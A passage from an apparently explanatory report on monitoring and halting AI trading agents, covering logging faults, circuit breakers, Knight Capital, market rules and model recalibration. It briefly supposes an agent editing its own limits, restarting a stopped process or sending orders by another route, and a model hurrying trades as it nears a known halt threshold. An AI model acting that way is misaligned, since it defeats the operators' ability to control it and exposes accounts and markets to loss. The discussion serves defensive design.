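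### False or missing records

AllPath has traded a paper account since August 2026. Zhang, who built and operates it, rejected two strategy changes that had passed every check. Each strategy is a file containing a reason for the position and rules for buying, selling and limiting losses. Ordinary code compares those rules with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. Language models answer Zhang's questions, and overnight they review the day's trading and can propose changes to the strategies. Every order passes through code that limits its size and the number of trades per day, and some orders also need Zhang's approval.

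In one incident, AllPath sent an order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed. The order filled at 09:34 on Tuesday, but AllPath displayed the submission time as the fill time, which misled the operator by about 17 hours. A monitor using the wrong time would have counted any overnight price move as market impact instead of delay, and might then have wrongly identified the impact formula as the cause.

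In another case, AllPath tried to trade options while the market was closed. The broker's server returned a success code but no order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. This used up five rules that could each fire only once, even though no trades had taken place. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

In one test by Barton and colleagues, 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. A monitor should therefore take orders and positions from the broker's own list rather than infer them from a success code. If the monitor can't confirm a position, the agent should place no new orders in that asset, because it might buy the same thing twice. Barton and colleagues also had to retract an apparent trading advantage after tracing it to faulty timestamps.

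### Execution faults

In AllPath's most serious incident, all four of its live strategies sat in draft status for days. The code monitored only active strategies, so it never armed their stop-losses. The log contained no false trades, and every page displayed the strategies as normal. Comparing predicted and actual results would have revealed the problem only after a price fell through a stop and no sale followed. To catch this earlier, the monitor has to compare the stops that should exist with the ones in force. AllPath now marks such strategies as "not monitored" wherever they appear.

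The operator found the unarmed stops by hand and the missing order numbers by reading the journal. Zhang credits the operator with finding the fill-time fault in one list of incidents, but in another credits a review before release that led to an incomplete fix. The automatic gates missed all three faults. They checked whether an order or a strategy change was allowed, and had no rule for a strategy that nobody was watching.

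Code caught or contained some other faults. For example, it rejected an invalid price from a data feed and contained an outage in which AllPath tried for two and a half hours to close option positions. This evidence covers one system over about seven weeks and includes only faults that somebody noticed, but it is still a good reason for a person to compare the log with the account regularly, even when no alarm has gone off.

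Missing stops also occurred on the Hyperliquid platform that Barton and colleagues studied. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without protective orders. They recommend combining the purchase and its stop in a single operation, so that an agent can't open a position without one.

The best data on whether stops work as declared come from *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Hygentra's study of 2,627 positions that its four agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. For each losing position, Hygentra compared the loss with the stop set at the start. A 1.2% loss on a position with a 1% stop counted as 1 point inside the stop and 0.2 points outside. Of the gross loss, 97.5% was inside the declared stops, and the typical losing trade closed almost exactly at its stop.

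There are reasons to be cautious about that figure. Only 483 positions (18%) involved real orders, all from 21 July onwards. The rest were simulations at live prices, in which a stop can fill at a price that a real order might not get. The calculation also weights every position equally, because about 89% of the records lack a position size, so the 97.5% is not a share of money lost. Hygentra sells access to trading agents and was studying its own, although it published the trade data so that others can repeat the calculations.

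The study also documents a serious execution fault. From 13 to 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration flag prevented the trading engine from executing stops and profit targets. The outage covered 13 days of the 38-day period of real orders. During the outage, 30 positions closed through reconciliation jobs and exchange records. When the engine resumed, it recorded overdue stops at their declared prices. Those entries would count as well-contained losses whatever price was actually available, so they are poor evidence that the stops worked.

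The outage even improved one agent's results. The percentage returns on Agent-3's trades added up to +9.9 points, or −4.7 without the trades the outage affected. An operator who looked only at profit would have had no reason to investigate. The exit reason stored with each trade made it possible to separate the outage's effect from the agent's own decisions.

Replaying an agent's decisions can also reveal execution faults, but the replay may have errors of its own. In the study by Jia and colleagues, a replay outperformed the paper-trading account by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates. Part of the gap came from a period when the account got no fills and from shares left over after incomplete sales. But the replay filled orders at the opening price while using some information from later in the day, which could have inflated its results.

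### Market change or world-model error

If the records and the execution are sound, the operator can rerun the world model with the market conditions that actually occurred. Suppose the agent's last 1,000 purchases cost an average of 12 basis points instead of the predicted 5. If the cost model predicts 11.5 when given the actual volume, volatility and spread, the formula is fine, and the error came from forecasts that missed a change in the market. If it still predicts 5.5, the formula or its parameters are wrong. One trade is too noisy to distinguish these cases, but if the cost of a single trade has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, the average of 1,000 independent trades has a standard error of only about 0.3.

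The distinction fails when the market changes in a way the model does not measure. If other traders start to detect the agent's orders and trade ahead of them, costs can rise even if volume and volatility stay the same. The rerun would suggest a model error, and the operator would have to recalibrate even though the model had once been right. Knowing when the gap began helps identify the cause, because a gap present since launch suggests the model was always wrong.

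Several agents failing at once can also suggest a market change, but agents with different models may still share a weakness. All four of Hygentra's agents lost money on average when volatility was low and Bitcoin had risen over the previous week, although they followed different strategies. These losses may be an effect of market conditions, or they may arise because three of the four mostly sold short, betting that prices would fall, and a slow rise would hurt them all. Comparing the results of their long and short trades in those weeks would help to separate the two explanations.

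Hygentra also tested whether Agent-1's losses came from poor execution or a poor strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Capping every loss at its declared stop, as if execution had been perfect, reduced the average loss to 0.023%, so faulty stops explained less than half of the original loss. The agent won 42.5% of its trades and needed 44.6% to break even, so its choice of trades seems to have been the main problem. Bad luck is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for its win rate, 40.1% to 45.0%, includes the break-even rate.

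### Changed agent behaviour

An agent can also start making different trades. The most direct test is to rerun it on the stored inputs from earlier decisions and see whether its choices differ. Some of a language model's answers will differ even if nothing has changed. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same market situations several times and required them to pick a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%.

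A single different answer proves little, so the operator has to compare how often each version makes a given choice. If the old version bought in 40 of 200 replays and the new one bought in 70, the difference is about 3.4 standard errors, assuming the replays are independent. The test is worth repeating from time to time even if the operator has changed nothing, because the provider of a hosted model may have updated it.

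Small technical edits to a prompt can affect decisions. Jia and colleagues shortened the required format of the models' replies so that software could read them more reliably. The recommendations of the model that assessed the economy then changed much more often than when the researchers repeated the original request. An operator might not see a new reply format as a change to the trading strategy, so the log should include the version of every part of the prompt.

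Old notes can have the same effect as an old prompt. One agent in the study by Barton and colleagues opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. Its current settings would not have explained those trades, so an investigator needs the instructions in force at the time of each trade and the text that the agent cited. The remedy is to clear the notes, since recalibrating a cost model would not change them.

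### Linked traces at DX Terminal Pro

The most complete published example of such records comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trading event that ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the event. Users funded 3,505 agents with real ether to trade 12 novelty tokens on a blockchain. They set five sliders for preferences such as risk and trade size, and could also write a strategy in plain language. Only the agents could place ordinary trades. They all used the same language model, and about every five minutes each agent checked the market and chose to buy, sell or do nothing. The event produced 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 actions on the blockchain.

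For each model call, the company linked the user's instructions and settings to the full prompt, a code identifying that prompt, the model's reply and reasoning, the proposed action, the validation results, the portfolio and the outcome on the blockchain. These links let an investigator distinguish failures that look alike in a summary. If an agent misses a trade, the model may have misinterpreted its instructions or relied on an outdated note, the user may have asked for something contradictory, or the validation checks may have correctly rejected the order. Similar records from tests before launch helped the company find and correct faults in the prompt.

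Barton and colleagues do not list a predicted cost or return among the linked fields. The traces can therefore help explain why an agent made a trade, but they cannot show whether the result matched its expectations. To compare the two, an operator would have to add a prediction to each trace before the order went out.

The company reports that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully. This figure covers only transactions that the system submitted, so it excludes malformed replies and trades that failed the policy checks. Suppose agents propose 1,000 trades, the checks reject 100, and 899 of the remaining 900 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, but only 89.9% of the proposed trades settled. Many of the rejections may be correct, so the other 10.1% is not a failure rate. An operator needs both rates to notice an agent that has started proposing impossible trades.

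Barton and colleagues acknowledge in their later study that the 99.9% comes from a single internal source. Outsiders can check the transactions that reached the public blockchain, but not the proposals that the company's software rejected. A settled transaction can also be a bad trade, and only 16.2% of the accounts finished the event with a profit.

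## Circuit breakers for trading agents

Finding the cause of an anomaly can take days, and an agent that keeps trading may lose a lot of money in the meantime. A circuit breaker restricts or stops the agent before the cause is known.

### States and transitions

A breaker is easiest to design as a machine with four states. In the trading state, the agent works normally. In the restricted state, it is limited to smaller orders or fewer assets. In the halted state, it can't open new positions. In the trial resumption state, it places small orders under tight limits before it returns to normal trading.

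For the earlier agent that makes 200 purchases of $500,000 a day, with the same CUSUM thresholds for cutting its size and halting it, the rules could look like this:

| Change of state | Example condition |
|---|---|
| Trading to restricted | The CUSUM passes 8.5, or the day's loss reaches half its limit |
| Trading or restricted to halted | The CUSUM passes 9.9, the day's loss reaches its limit, the agent's positions differ from the broker's, or a person presses the stop button |
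| Restricted to trading | The CUSUM is below 3 after at least 200 smaller orders |
| Halted to trial resumption | Someone has fixed the cause, all records agree, and an authorised person approves |
| Trial resumption to halted | Any trigger fires, with loss limits at half their normal level |
| Trial resumption to trading | The agent completes 100 orders with normal gaps, and an authorised person approves again |

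A halted agent cannot return directly to trading, because the repair may not have worked. The breaker should also save its state permanently. Otherwise, restarting the software could let a halted agent resume trading immediately. Missing data should trigger the breaker too, since an account whose price feed has frozen shows no losses.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Detects quickly | Can miss |
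|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | Rising costs or a faulty cost model | Losses on positions the agent already holds |
| Daily loss | A sudden large loss | A small loss repeated every day |
| Drawdown | Losses that build up over several days | A faulty agent in a rising market |
| Order rate | Software loops and duplicate orders | A few very large mistakes |
| Failed reconciliation | Missing fills and unknown positions | Bad trades with accurate records |

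The last two triggers can be strict because random variation rarely sets them off. An agent that buys once every two minutes has no reason to start ten purchases in one minute. A mismatch between the agent's positions and the broker's is a definite error, although the breaker should allow a short delay for late reports.

A drawdown limit is awkward to reset. A halted agent can't trade back to its old peak, so the operator has to measure the next drawdown from the current, lower value. Each reset then allows another loss up to the limit. With a 10% limit, an operator who resets it twice will have lost about 27% by the third halt.

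### Why an agent needs both gap and loss triggers

Suppose the same agent's daily profit averages $100,000 with a standard deviation of $200,000, and its daily loss limit is $500,000. If each purchase then costs 10 basis points more than predicted, the agent pays an extra $100,000 a day and its average profit falls to zero. The CUSUM halts it after about 20 purchases, when it has paid about $10,000 extra.

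The loss limit would trip much later. If daily profits are normally distributed and the breaker checks them at the close, a loss above $500,000 now happens about once in 160 trading days. Over that time, the higher costs would add up to about $16 million. A drawdown limit of $2 million would take about 125 trading days to trip, on average.

The gap trigger is faster because it excludes most of the market's noise. Over a day, the random errors in 200 cost predictions add up to a standard deviation of about $7,000, so an extra $100,000 is obvious. The same $100,000 is only half a standard deviation of daily profit.

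However, a gap trigger covers only what the agent predicted. If the agent holds $5 million of shares and the price falls 10% on bad news, it loses $500,000 while its cost predictions remain accurate. The trigger also depends on a correct record. A software bug that copies the actual cost into the prediction field would make every gap zero.

A loss limit needs only the value of the account, so it can catch problems that nobody anticipated. The operator should base it on how much the account can afford to lose. The limit doesn't guarantee a maximum loss, because the price can fall far past it overnight or before the agent's positions are sold.

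### What to do with orders and positions

The mildest kind of halt only blocks new orders. Orders already waiting at the exchange can still fill, so the breaker usually has to cancel them too. It should normally leave stop-loss orders in place because they protect existing positions. An order can also fill while its cancellation is on the way, so the breaker should assume the order might fill until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

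A halt can also permit trades that reduce risk. These are simple to identify for one asset, because an agent with 10,000 shares can sell up to 10,000. They are harder to identify when positions offset each other. If the agent owns $10 million of one oil company's shares and has sold short $10 million of another's, selling the first holding leaves a $10 million bet that the second company's share price will fall. The breaker should therefore measure the risk of the whole portfolio, or close both positions together.

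Closing every position is the most drastic option, and it can cost more than holding. Suppose a halted agent owns 400,000 shares at $50, worth $20 million. The stock normally trades 4 million shares a day with a daily volatility of 2%, but today it will trade only 1 million and its volatility is 4%. With Y at 0.9, the square-root formula gives these costs:

| When the agent sells | Average price impact | Cost |
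|---|---|---|
| Today | 152 basis points | $304,000 |
| After the market returns to normal | 38 basis points | $76,000 |

Selling now costs an extra $228,000, and probably more, because the formula may be unreliable for an order equal to 40% of a day's volume. If the operator has no reason to expect the price to fall further, holding is cheaper on average.

Holding is also riskier. At today's volatility, the daily change in the position's value has a standard deviation of $800,000, so there is about a 5% chance of losing more than $1.3 million by tomorrow. If that loss would wipe out the account, it makes sense to pay the $228,000. Otherwise, the operator could sell part of the position or use index futures to hedge against a general market fall. The breaker would have to allow the futures trade even though it opens a new position.

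After a failed reconciliation, the breaker should not close positions automatically. If the log shows 10,000 shares that the account never received, selling them to close the position would leave the account short 10,000 shares.

### Independence and resumption

An agent that can run code might be able to edit its own limits, restart a stopped process or send orders by another route. The breaker should therefore run as a separate program with its own credentials, and take prices directly from the market and positions directly from the broker. Ideally, every order would have to pass through it.

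A circuit breaker should also stop the agent if the breaker itself fails. One way is to give the agent permission to trade for ten seconds at a time, which the breaker keeps renewing. If the breaker crashes, the permission expires. This causes some unnecessary halts, but without it, a crashed breaker would leave the agent trading with no limits. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running an agent. That seems unlikely for a breaker that only compares a few numbers with fixed limits.

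A trading agent should be easier to stop than to restart. Any member of staff should be able to halt it, and the firm can also let the agent halt itself. Only a designated person who isn't responsible for the agent's profits should approve a restart. An automatic restart may be reasonable after a brief loss of data, if the breaker limits the number allowed per day.

The trial period resembles the way some firms launch new algorithms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covers ten firms that trade with their own money, describes small pilot trades that staff examine closely before the firm expands the algorithm's trading.

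Small orders are a poor test of a price-impact model, though. If an error in the square-root formula adds 10 basis points to full-size orders, it adds only about 3 to orders a tenth of the size. If the noise stays the same, detecting the error with 80% power takes about 62 of the smaller orders, instead of six or seven full-size ones. The operator should raise the order size in steps and check the gaps at each step.

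### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router produced millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, America's securities regulator.

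The router split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No one checked the work, so Power Peg remained on that server. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and never retested Power Peg. When orders with the reused flag reached the missed server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

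From about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

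Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. At their average rate of growth, these positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second.

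The SEC's order gives only totals, so it doesn't show how Knight's loss grew minute by minute. The loss averages about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, but some of it may have come later, as Knight closed the positions.

Comparing the shares filled with the shares ordered would have exposed the fault almost immediately. The SEC criticises Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Unlike a gap in trading costs, this comparison has no noise. An order for 1,000 shares should never produce fills for 1,001, so a single excess fill justifies a halt. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded the parent orders as filled but did not pass that information to the router.

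The breaker needs a limit on the gross position, which adds purchases and short sales together. A limit on net exposure would have been much less useful, because the two sides largely offset each other. The net position was about $350 million, 5% of the gross position.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule.

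### American and European rules

Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to American trading venues. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires these brokers to have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have inappropriate prices or sizes or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade.

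The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. It must review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule sets no amounts. According to Mondaq, answers from SEC staff in 2014 left the choice of limits to the broker's "reasonable business judgment".

That judgment is sometimes poor. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, left some order types out of their price checks or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. FINRA's latest annual report also covers AI agents and, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), suggests that autonomous agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

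The European Union's Regulation 2017/589, which British regulators also apply, has more detailed rules on stopping trading. Its *General Organisational Requirements* include limits on order prices, order sizes and the number of messages, and a cap on repeated executions of a strategy. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system must disable it automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

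Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. The kill function doesn't have to close positions. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, which gives them good reason not to sell everything at once.

Firms must continuously monitor their market and credit risk after trades. They must also reconcile their logs with records from trading venues and brokers, in real time if those records arrive in real time. When a post-trade control triggers, the firm must take appropriate action, which can include adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds. Knight's router, at its average pace, would have made about 7,400 more trades in that time.

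A trading venue can act if the firm doesn't. The EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation require venues to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders.

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor Regulation 2017/589 explicitly requires firms to compare an algorithm's predicted costs or returns with its results. An agent with an outdated cost model could stay within every limit under either rule.

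European regulators issued further guidance after the mistaken Citigroup order set off a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, is not binding. It calls for essentially the control that Knight lacked, a check of the cumulative size of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop can't exceed the parent order's size.

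ESMA also says that a trader should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the block's settings. Traders should not split an order to get around the limit either. The people who monitor trading must include someone independent of the trader, and the head of the same trading desk does not qualify. ESMA considers IT departments unsuitable for this role because they lack the authority and tools to challenge a trader.

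ESMA advises firms, in fairly general terms, to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI and other advanced systems when they set their limits, even if a conventional algorithm places the orders. The FCA found that all ten firms in its review had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined who owned those controls. In an emergency, that could leave staff unsure who has the authority to stop or restart an agent.

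### Market-wide halts

An exchange's circuit breaker stops trading for everyone, unlike a firm's own breaker, which stops only that firm's trading. American exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

An individual agent's breaker has to allow for these halts. A plan to close all positions won't work while the exchange is shut, and a gap monitor may classify the frozen prices as a calm market.

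The main objection to market-wide halts is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before trading stops, which pushes prices towards the level that triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in a theoretical model in 1994. In a model published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, Hui Chen and colleagues found that a halt rule can lower prices, raise volatility and make the halt itself more likely.

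China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. The country's new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index triggered both the pause and the closure. On 7 January it triggered both again after less than 15 minutes of actual trading, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

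This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rule caused the falls. Markets usually approach a limit because of bad news, and the same news could push them through it. The Chinese levels were also very close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as it reopened.

American halts have a better record. In March 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days but did not fall 13% on any of them, although it closed 12% lower on 16 March. A group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But four halts during one crisis are too few to rule out a magnet effect, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

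Very short pauses can help too. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a futures exchange automatically stopped trading in its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. A pause gives buyers time to return, which is most useful when prices fall because of a temporary shortage of buyers rather than bad news.

Agents' own breakers could create a similar problem. If many agents sell everything after a 5% loss, the first sales lower the price and trigger more. An agent could also change its behaviour as it approaches a known limit. For example, a language model told in its prompt that it will be halted at a $500,000 loss might hurry its trades when the loss reaches $480,000. This is another reason for halts to block new risk by default, and to close positions only when holding them is too dangerous.

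### The Bank of England and faulty AI models

Existing market-wide halts respond to prices, whatever the cause. In her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026), Breeden said the Bank of England wants to explore whether markets also need guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

Breeden is concerned that AI trading agents might respond in the same way to the same event and amplify a fall in prices, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their operators intended. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of an agent's design cause this herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy goals in agents' objectives.

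The speech followed criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee, which in January accused the Bank and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, as Computer Weekly reported. In a letter that lawmakers published in April, the Bank rejected that description and said it was already running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Seers (2026) presents the June speech as a change of position after years of British regulators insisting that existing rules were sufficient.

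Breeden did not propose a trigger, a threshold or a date, and no rule or formal consultation on an AI-specific halt appears to have followed by the autumn of 2026. The hardest part of designing such a halt would be finding a way to establish, during a crash, that faulty AI is responsible. Exchanges already have halts based on prices, which don't require identifying the cause.

A selective halt could stop only the agents that use a particular faulty model. European rules already require firms to be able to identify which algorithm is responsible for each order, but an exchange would also need to know which language model the algorithm used. Halting these agents might make prices fall faster if they were also placing many of the market's buy orders.

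### Pause functions on blockchains

Many blockchain contracts have a pause function. The contract stores an on/off setting, and its other functions check that setting before they do anything. When the contract is paused, those functions reject the transaction. Usually only one account or a small group of key holders can change the setting.

A pause takes effect only when the network adds it to a block, which takes around 12 seconds on Ethereum if there are no delays. An attacker can sometimes empty a contract in a single transaction, so the pause may protect only the money that is left. Some pause functions also expire, to limit the power of the people who hold the keys. When an attacker took more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, its operators could not pause many of the older pools because their pause functions had expired.

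A pause can also trap an agent's money. If a lending contract blocks every function, a borrower can't repay the loan or add collateral while the price moves against it. A well-designed contract may therefore pause new loans but keep accepting repayments. The agent's risk limits should allow for the chance that it can't exit a position.

An operator can stop one agent without pausing the contract. The operator can revoke the agent's permission to spend, but that is itself a transaction, and the agent's pending trades may execute first. A faster method is to have the breaker control the signing key, as in systems that keep the key away from the language model. The breaker can then stop signing new transactions immediately, although it still has to track or try to replace any already sent.

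## Recalibrating the agent's world model

An operator who has traced a gap to the world model can correct the model, but a correction based on too little evidence makes the next predictions worse.

### Correcting after every miss

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to demonstrate the problem. A person drops marbles through it onto a mark on a table, and they scatter around the mark even when the aim is right. Moving the funnel after every drop to cancel out the last miss doubles the variance of the misses compared with leaving the funnel in place.

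A cost model behaves the same way if the agent corrects it after every trade:

new prediction = old prediction + λ × gap

λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the true average cost never changes, and each trade adds independent noise with variance σ². Every correction carries some of that noise into the prediction, whose own variance settles at λσ² ÷ (2 − λ). The next trade's noise is independent of the prediction, so the two variances add up:

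variance of the error = σ² + λσ² ÷ (2 − λ) = 2σ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Full correction (λ = 1) gives 2σ², as in Deming's experiment, while λ = 0.1 gives only about 1.05σ². But a low weight also slows the response to a real change, because each trade removes only a fraction λ of the remaining error:

| Weight λ | Variance of the error | Trades to absorb 90% of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00σ² | 1 |
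| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.05σ² | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1.005σ² | 230 |

The best weight, λ, depends on how often and how much costs change. If they shift by δ standard deviations once every T trades, the average squared error is lowest when λ is about δ ÷ √T. For an agent that makes 200 purchases a day, with a shift of one standard deviation every quarter (12,600 trades), the best λ is about 0.009. The agent would then need nearly 80 trades to absorb half of a change.

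Overcorrection can also be hard to undo. Suppose purchases cost 5 basis points on average, but one happens to cost 25. If the agent fully corrects its prediction to match, it predicts 25 for the next purchase and rejects any trade with a smaller expected gain. If that rules out all its trades, it gets no new fills, and the prediction stays at 25. The operator can prevent this by having the agent keep making a few small trades regardless of the prediction.

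### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates a new weight for every trade:

weight = P ÷ (P + r)

P is the agent's uncertainty about the true average cost, expressed as a variance, and r is the variance of the noise on this trade. The filter multiplies the gap by the weight and adds the result to the prediction. It then reduces P to (1 − weight) × P because the trade provided information, and adds a small amount q to P because the true average cost may change before the next trade.

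Suppose a new agent predicts a cost of 5 basis points with an uncertainty of 5, so P is 25. The noise on a quick order is 10 basis points, so r is 100 and the weight is 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2. If the order costs 12 basis points, the gap is 7 and the new prediction is 6.4. For a slow order with noise of 80 basis points, the weight would be only 0.004, and the same gap would raise the prediction by about 0.03. With a fixed weight, that gap would raise the prediction by the same amount for both orders.

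If q is zero, the weight keeps shrinking until new trades have almost no effect on the estimate. If q is 0.01, the weight settles near 0.01. This value of q means the true cost wanders by about 1.4 basis points over a day of 200 trades.

If the filter has the right settings, the gaps divided by √(P + r) should average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one gap should not help to predict the next. If successive gaps tend to have opposite signs, the filter is correcting too much. In Deming's experiment, the correlation between successive gaps is −0.5. If they tend to have the same sign, the filter is correcting too little.

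The filter adjusts slowly to a sudden jump in costs because it is designed for small movements. An operator who has confirmed a CUSUM alarm can reset P to 25. The weight then returns to 0.2 and falls again as new trades come in.

### Adjusting, refitting or replacing the model

Adjusting one parameter takes the least data. If every purchase costs about 7 basis points more than predicted, the operator can add 7 basis points to each prediction. With noise of 10 basis points, 200 trades are enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.7 basis points.

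Refitting estimates all the parameters again from recent trades. It can correct errors that differ between small and large orders, but the operator has to choose how far back to go. A short period gives noisy estimates, and a long one includes trades from before the change.

An operator has to replace a formula that has the wrong shape. On Hyperliquid, the impact of public orders grew with size to the power of 0.303, instead of the 0.5 that the square-root formula assumes. An operator could adjust the square-root formula to fit orders of one size, but for orders four times as large it would then predict twice the impact, when the actual impact would be only about 1.5 times as large.

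Some evidence supports trying a smaller change before retraining. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared nine ways of maintaining a model as its data changed. When the change made the model less accurate, the methods that did best moved only a threshold, without retraining the model. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), retraining a model every year for nine years gave an average AUC of 0.661. A policy that intervened only when it detected drift reached 0.641, with one retraining and two lighter recalibrations. The paper reports costs of 45 and 12 units, but by its own weights the second figure should be 7.

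Small revisions work less well when part of the old model has become false. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) had language-model agents work out the rules of a simulated business system, which then changed three times. After each change, some agents revised their existing world model and others built a new one. Revision gave better average results with all three language models. But after the last change, starting again scored 3 to 10 points higher out of 100 with all three, because the revised world models still included a rule that no longer existed. An agent's trading notes could have the same problem, so the operator should add new rules and also check whether each old one still holds.

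### When retraining repays its cost

Retraining, the machine-learning term for fitting a model again on newer data, takes computing time and staff time, and the new model may be worse than the old one. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule:

retrain if the probability of a change > cost of retraining ÷ cost of keeping an outdated model

If retraining costs $10,000 and an outdated model would lose $100,000, the operator should retrain once the probability of a change exceeds 10%. This assumes that retraining removes the whole error. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles to 20%.

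Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derive an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. In money terms, it is:

largest number of retrainings = T − √(c ÷ s)

T is the number of periods, c is the cost of retraining, and s is the most that one period's newer training data can save in any later period. With 12 weeks, a cost of $20,000 and a saving of at most $500 a week, the best schedule has no more than five retrainings. If the saving is at most $100, the best schedule has none. The limit is most useful for gradual change. If a sudden change could make last week's model useless, s is large and the limit rules out few schedules.

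Regol and colleagues also built a method that forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible replacements, and retrains when that is likely to lower the total cost. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. One task was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. In hindsight, the best schedule for this task was never to retrain when retraining was expensive, and to retrain 5.6 times on average when it was cheap. The new method averaged 0.1 and 2.5 retrainings, respectively. A monitor using the drift detector ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it did not take the cost into account.

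A drift alarm alone is therefore a poor reason to retrain. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes the same point and presents a method that uses past forecast errors to learn when retraining is likely to help.

Retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than waiting for an alarm. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule beat both an error threshold and the drift detector ADWIN after sudden or gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. The error threshold used most of its retrainings on noise before the change, while ADWIN missed gradual changes. Alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between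 two states.

Part of the schedule's advantage comes from the test's design. The artificial data always changed at the halfway point, so an evenly spaced schedule was certain to have about half its retrainings left. An operator does not know when the next change will come or how many there will be.

Dasari's other main result is more useful for a cost model. When the model also made a small correction after every observation, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a meaningful margin in any of 54 comparisons. The models were simple linear classifiers that received each correct answer immediately. Trading costs are known almost as quickly, so a small correction after each trade could remove much of the need for scheduled refits. The result may not apply to a model of 20-day returns, because each return is known only about a month after the prediction.

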